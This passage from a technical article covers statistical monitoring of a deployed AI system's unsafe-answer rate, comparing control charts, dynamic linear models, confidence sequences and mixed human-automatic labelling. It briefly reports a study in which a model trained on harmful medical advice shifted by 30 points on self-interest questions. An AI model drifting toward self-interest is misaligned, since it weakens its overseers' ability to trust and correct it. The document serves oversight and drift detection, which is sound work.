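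The estimated level gives evidence of drift that the errors do not. After each update it trails the true level by only (1 − A) × 0.30 = 0.25 points, which is five days' rise. The operator can therefore compare it with a fixed reference value, such as the 5% measured at release. If the operator tolerates a rise of up to 1 point, the useful figure is the probability that the level is above 6%. The table shows the average path, on which noise cancels out.

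| Day | True level | Estimated level | Probability that the level is above 6% | Average standardised error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.0% | 5.76% | 29% | 0.24 |
| 30 | 6.5% | 6.25% | 71% | 0.25 |
| 40 | 7.0% | 6.75% | 95% | 0.25 |
| 60 | 8.0% | 7.75% | Over 99% | 0.25 |

The true level crosses 6% on day 20, and the probability passes 95% near day 40. Five days of this delay come from the filter's lag and 15 from its margin of error. Noise in the readings can move the date by about a week in either direction. With 1,600 prompts a day instead of 400, the probability would reach 95% near day 32 on the average path.

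False alarms are very rare if the level stays at the reference value, because the estimate would have to be 1.73 points too high, more than five times its standard deviation around a constant level. But a W of 0.04 implies that the level wanders. Even without a trend, it would be more than 1 point above its starting value on day 60 about a quarter of the time. An alarm in such a case is correct, but it shows only that the level is high, not that it will keep rising.

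The reference value also needs to be precise. If it is the average of 30 daily runs, its uncertainty delays the alarm by only a day or two. If it comes from a single run of 400 prompts, the probability doesn't pass 95% until about day 64.

### What a slope term adds

A model with a slope can estimate the rise. With the slope's evolution variance at 0.0001, as before, the average forecast error peaks at 0.19 points after about ten days and then falls towards zero. The error monitor becomes even less useful, because the model's forecasts now include the deterioration.

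The lag in the estimated level also fades. However, the slope adds uncertainty, which raises the standard deviation of the level estimate from 0.45 to 0.49 points. The two effects nearly cancel, so the probability of a level above 6% passes 95% only two days earlier, on day 38 instead of day 40.

An alarm based on the slope would work poorly because the slope estimate's standard deviation, 0.05 points a day, is as large as the slope itself. Even after the estimate has caught up with the true slope, the probability that the slope is positive is only 84% on the average path. Reducing the slope's evolution variance to 0.000001 cuts the standard deviation to 0.014, but the estimate then adjusts so slowly that the probability takes about 130 days to reach 95%, by which time the unsafe rate has risen by 6.5 points.

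The slope is more useful for planning. On day 60, the local-level model forecasts a rate of 7.8% for day 90, and the model with a slope forecasts 9.4%. If the rise continues, the true rate will be 9.5%.

### Control charts

Factories have monitored production against fixed targets for about a century. The simplest tool is the Shewhart chart, which gives an alarm when one reading falls more than a set number of standard deviations from the target. With the usual limit of three, the operator in the running example would get an alarm for any reading above 8.3%. If the level stayed at 5%, the chart would give a false alarm on the high side about once every two years. During the slow rise, it has an even chance of giving an alarm by day 33.

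A Shewhart chart ignores all earlier readings. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which Page introduced in 1954, adds them up. Let zₜ be the reading's distance above the reference in standard deviations. The chart then tracks

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + zₜ − k)

and gives an alarm when Sₜ exceeds a limit h. The allowance k makes the sum drift back to zero when nothing has changed. With k = 0.5 and h = 4.77, the false alarm rate is the same as for the Shewhart chart. Five days in a row with 27 unsafe answers each would set it off, although 27 is within the normal range for a single day. During the slow rise, the alarm typically comes after a little over three weeks.

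The filtered level can also serve as a control chart, because in the steady state it is an exponentially weighted average of the readings. An alarm threshold 0.93 points above the reference would give about the same false alarm rate as the other two charts. The average path of the filtered level crosses that threshold on day 24, about as early as the CUSUM. The 95% rule takes until day 40 because it tests whether the level has risen by more than 1 point, rather than whether it has risen at all.

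A CUSUM of the model's own forecast errors, tuned to the average of 0.25 and with the same false alarm rate, would need about two and a half months to detect the rise, because the filter has already absorbed most of the change before the errors reach the chart.

### Fixed and moving baselines

Many monitoring systems compare each reading with a rolling window of recent ones instead of a fixed reference. In the slow rise, a reading is on average only 0.78 points above the mean of the previous 30 days, however long the rise continues. With limits of three standard deviations, such a system would raise an alarm about once every 12 weeks, while the level rises by about 4 points over the same period.

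Comparing averages over whole windows helps if the windows are long enough. Each week's average is 0.35 points above the previous week's, but the difference has a standard deviation of 0.58 points. For two consecutive 30-day windows, the difference is 1.5 points, with a standard deviation of 0.28 points. The monthly comparison would almost certainly detect the rise, but only after 60 days.

Testing each release only against the one before it can cause the same problem as a rolling window. Six releases that each add half a point raise the rate from 5% to 8%. With 1,600 answers per version, the difference between consecutive versions has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, so each step could easily pass as noise. Comparing the latest version with the first would reveal the full three-point increase.

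A fixed reference can raise an alarm over changes the operator intended. If an operator decides to let a medical chatbot discuss drug doses, a grader that applies the old rules will count more answers as unsafe, and the alarm will stay on. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt (2026), in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems*, found in simulations that fixed baselines flag legitimate change, while adaptive baselines can adjust to slow, harmful change and miss it.

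### The problem of testing every day

Daily test results can be hard to interpret. MarginLab's public tracker tests Claude Code on programming tasks every day, and in January 2026 it measured a drop in the success rate from 58% to 54% over 655 runs. A post on the news site frontpage called the drop statistically significant. In the replies, one reader objected that the daily threshold of ±14 points made the daily results meaningless, and another asked whether the tracker should correct for multiple comparisons.

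A co-author of the SWE-bench benchmarks noted in the same discussion that the tracker seemed to run 50 tasks once a day. If so, the binomial formula gives a daily standard deviation of 7.0 points, so the threshold of ±14 is about what a 95% test requires. The co-author suggested running 300 tasks five or ten times a day. Five runs of 300 would reduce the standard deviation to 1.3 points at most, but would require 30 times as many task attempts.

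For 655 runs, the binomial standard deviation is 1.9 points, so a 4-point drop is barely significant (p = 0.04) if the baseline of 58% is exact. If the baseline came from a similar number of runs, p would be about 0.14. The evidence may be somewhat stronger than these p-values indicate, because repeating the same tasks makes the real noise smaller than the binomial formula predicts.

Any tracker that tests its results daily has a multiple comparisons problem. If nothing has changed, 30 independent daily tests at the 5% level have a 79% chance of giving at least one false alarm. Testing only monthly averages still gives a 46% chance over a year, and testing a rolling monthly average every day raises it further.

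A later tracker avoids much of this problem by fixing its comparisons in advance. In *We measured Opus 5.5 for 30 days. Here's what we found*, the developer NinjaHawk (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 the same 78 questions every day, using a fixed version of Claude Code. Accuracy was 58.4% over the first ten days, which served as the baseline, then 59.2% and 57.1% over the next two ten-day windows. NinjaHawk had set a threshold for a change before collecting the data, and neither difference met it.

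NinjaHawk chose the questions from a pool of 2,336. In screening, the model had answered about 97% of the pool always correctly or always wrongly. Small changes rarely show up on such questions, so the panel consists of ones the model got right only some of the time, but many of these turned out to be badly written. An audit of 80 questions found eight answer keys that looked wrong and around 30 ambiguous questions. NinjaHawk kept the panel unchanged because dropping questions midway would have changed the measurement.

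Even with a sound design, the tracker could reliably detect only changes of about 6.6 points between ten-day windows. A decline of 0.05 points a day would take more than four months to become that large. NinjaHawk also lowered the model's reasoning effort to test whether the tracker would detect the change. At the lowest setting, accuracy fell by 8.3 points, with a standard error of 4.5, while output tokens fell by 62%. Answer length can therefore reveal some changes sooner than the score. A sudden change in length would give an operator reason to investigate, but it would not be evidence that the answers had become less safe.

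### Intervals that stay valid under repeated looks

A confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each day, with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value. The operator can check it every day and stop at any time without raising the chance of a false alarm above 5%.

One way to build the sequence is to test every possible level. For each candidate level, the analyst computes the probability of the readings if the true level differed from it, averaged over a range of differences, and divides this by their probability if the candidate were correct. For the correct candidate, this ratio starts at 1 and its expected value stays at 1. Because the ratio is also never negative, it has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. Each day's interval contains the candidates whose ratio is still below 20.

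If the noise is normal with a known variance V, the interval after t days is the average of all the readings so far, plus or minus

√[2V(1 + ct)/(ct²) × ln(√(1 + ct)/0.05)].

The constant c determines when the sequence is tightest relative to an ordinary interval. With c = 0.133, which suits a horizon of about 60 days, the margin on day 60 is 0.43 points. An ordinary 95% interval has a margin of 0.28 points but is valid only for a single look. The sequence is wider because it has to remain valid when checked every day.

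If the level changes, the sequence covers the level's running average since monitoring began, which responds slowly to drift. When the slow rise starts on the first day of monitoring, the sequence for the average path excludes the 5% reference on day 26. If 100 stable days come first, they dilute the rise, and the alarm comes 40 days after the rise begins. Showing that the running average is more than 1 point above the reference takes 57 days in the first case and 99 in the second. The operator can limit the dilution by starting a new sequence every few months, but then has to divide the 5% error probability among the sequences to keep the same overall guarantee.

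The table compares the methods on the slow rise. The days count from the start of the rise.

| Method | Main assumptions | False alarms | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shewhart chart | Level normally constant, V known | About one in two years | Day 33 |
| CUSUM | Level normally constant, V known | About one in two years | A little over three weeks |
| DLM, 95% probability of a rise above 1 point | V and W correct | At most 5% of alarms | Day 40 |
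| Chart with a 30-day rolling baseline | Slow change is harmless | Less than one a year | About one in 12 weeks |
| Confidence sequence for any rise in the running average | V known | At most a 5% chance of ever having one | Day 26, or day 40 after 100 stable days |

The methods' false alarm rates have different meanings. The CUSUM will eventually give a false alarm if it runs long enough, whereas the confidence sequence probably never will. The DLM's false alarm rate is accurate if the level moves as the model assumes. A grader fault lasting several weeks could set off any method that uses a fixed reference.

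### Combining a few human labels with many automatic ones

A shortage of reliable labels also delays alarms. Human reviewers are slow and expensive, while automatic graders are cheap but biased. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses labels from both in a confidence sequence.

The method takes the grader's rate on a large sample and corrects it using a small sample that both the grader and people have labelled. For example, a grader might flag 6% of 1,500 answers. On another 100 answers, it flags seven and human reviewers find five unsafe. The grader's rate is 2 points too high on the checked answers, so the corrected estimate is 4%. The correction removes the grader's bias on average, however poor the grader is.

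The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the grader's labels and the human ones. With n human labels, N further answers labelled only by the grader, and the best weight on the grader's labels, the variance of the estimate is

(σ²/n)[1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N)],

where σ² is the variance of one human label. If ρ is 0.8 and N is 15 times n, the variance falls to 40% of its value with human labels alone. The operator would otherwise need 2.5 times as many human labels. If the grader's labels are unrelated to the human ones, the best weight is zero and they add nothing.

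Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small language model that answered exam-style questions. Each time step supplied one question with a true label and 15 without. From step 200, they introduced questions that the model could not answer correctly. The average error rate since the start crossed the allowed limit at step 280. The method gave an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 when it used only the true labels. Better automatic labels led to earlier alarms. The alarm came at step 450 with the strongest labelling model, GPT-4.1, and a weight that adapted to the data.

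In a test with increasingly noisy images, the error rate crossed the limit at step 600. The alarm came at about step 760 with both kinds of label and step 800 with true labels only. Using both kinds of label was useful in these tests, but it left most of the delay in place. The tests allowed a total false alarm probability of up to 25%, and lowering that maximum would delay the alarms further.

The delay arises partly because the method, like the confidence sequence in the running example, tests the average since monitoring began. Zhang and colleagues use this average because they want to detect persistent deterioration. An operator more interested in the current level can put the corrected daily estimate into a dynamic linear model (DLM), using the estimate's variance as that day's V. The DLM would follow recent changes more quickly, but the alarm would no longer have a guarantee that holds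 without a model of how the level moves.

### How much change a quiet monitor could miss

If a monitor gives no alarm, the system may be stable, or the monitor may be too imprecise to detect a change. Kaplan measures this precision before testing for drift. In the null test, 40 versions of two small models each answered the same questions twice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two samples should exclude zero by chance in about two of the 40 cases. It did so in two cases for questions about self-interest, one for the test of accepting oversight, and none for the test of refusing harmful requests.

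The minimum detectable drift is the smallest change that a test would detect 80% of the time. It equals 2.8 standard errors of the difference. For self-interest, Kaplan's test could detect a drift of about 3 points when the main model reasoned before answering, but only drifts of 6.5 points or more with its reasoning off. For harmful requests, which had only 35 questions, the minimum was between 11 and 23 points. A safety test of that size could easily miss a rise in the unsafe rate from 5% to 10%.

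In the running example, the minimum detectable drift is 0.79 points for a comparison of two 30-day averages and 1.6 points for two weekly averages. Before monitoring starts, an operator can use these figures to decide how many prompts to send.

When a test finds no change, Kaplan reports an equivalence bound, the smallest range around zero that contains the 90% interval for the difference. For example, if this month's average unsafe rate is 0.1 points higher than last month's and the interval runs from −0.36 to 0.56 points, the bound is ±0.56 points. The operator can then report that any change is probably smaller than 0.56 points, instead of reporting "no significant change" and leaving readers to guess how large a change is possible.

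A narrow bound applies only to the conditions of the test. For Kaplan's model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful medical advice, the bound on the change in self-interest was ±3 points with reasoning on, but self-interest changed by 30 points with reasoning off. Kaplan also found that an unmodified model's results varied by up to about 3 points between servers. The intervals for some comparisons didn't include this variation, so their bounds are somewhat too narrow.

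### Combining the alarms

A DLM and a fixed-reference test complement each other because they can fail for different reasons. The DLM estimates the current level and handles missing days, unequal samples and known releases. But its results depend on W, which is often estimated as zero. If W is zero and the filter has already processed 100 stable days, it would take about 93 days from the start of the slow rise, instead of 40, to reach a 95% probability that the level is above 6%. A CUSUM on the raw readings doesn't use W and would still give an alarm in a little over three weeks.

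An operator could therefore keep the forecast-error monitor for sudden faults and run a confidence sequence in the background for decisions that need a strict limit on false alarms, such as reporting a breach to a regulator or a customer. Both would use the same probe results and reference value, with a tolerance chosen in advance.

The right response depends on which alarm goes off. Xie lists several possible responses, which are recalibration, switching to a fallback, auditing, human review and suspending a feature. The table shows one way an operator might match them to the alarms.

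| Alarm | Likely meaning | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Large forecast error | Unusual day, fault or step change | Rerun the probe set the same day and check the grader and recent changes |
| CUSUM only | Lasting rise, perhaps within the tolerance | Send more prompts each day and regrade the anchor set |
| DLM gives a 95% probability of exceeding the tolerance | Rise too large to accept | Confirm with new data, start a human review and pause further releases |
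| Confidence sequence excludes the tolerated range | Rise in the long-run average that doesn't depend on W | Audit the system and fall back to an earlier version or suspend the affected feature |

An operator should not wait for the final alarm if a confirmed fault is causing serious harm. The confidence sequence is slow by design, and suspending a feature for a day may do much less harm than leaving it on for another month.

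Confirming an alarm requires new answers, because an alarm is more likely after a run of readings that are high by chance, and reusing those readings would exaggerate the rise. On day 40 of the slow rise, when the true rate is 7%, the rate measured from 1,600 extra answers would have a standard deviation of 0.64 percentage points. It would typically be about three standard deviations above the reference, which is enough to remove most doubt about whether the rise is noise. The operator should also have people check some of the answers graded unsafe, in case the grader is at fault.

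If the review finds that the change was intended, the operator can approve a new reference value and restart the CUSUM and the confidence sequence. The operator should record the date of the decision, the reason for it and the name of the person responsible. The original reference should stay on the chart so that people can see the total increase in the unsafe rate over a series of approved changes.
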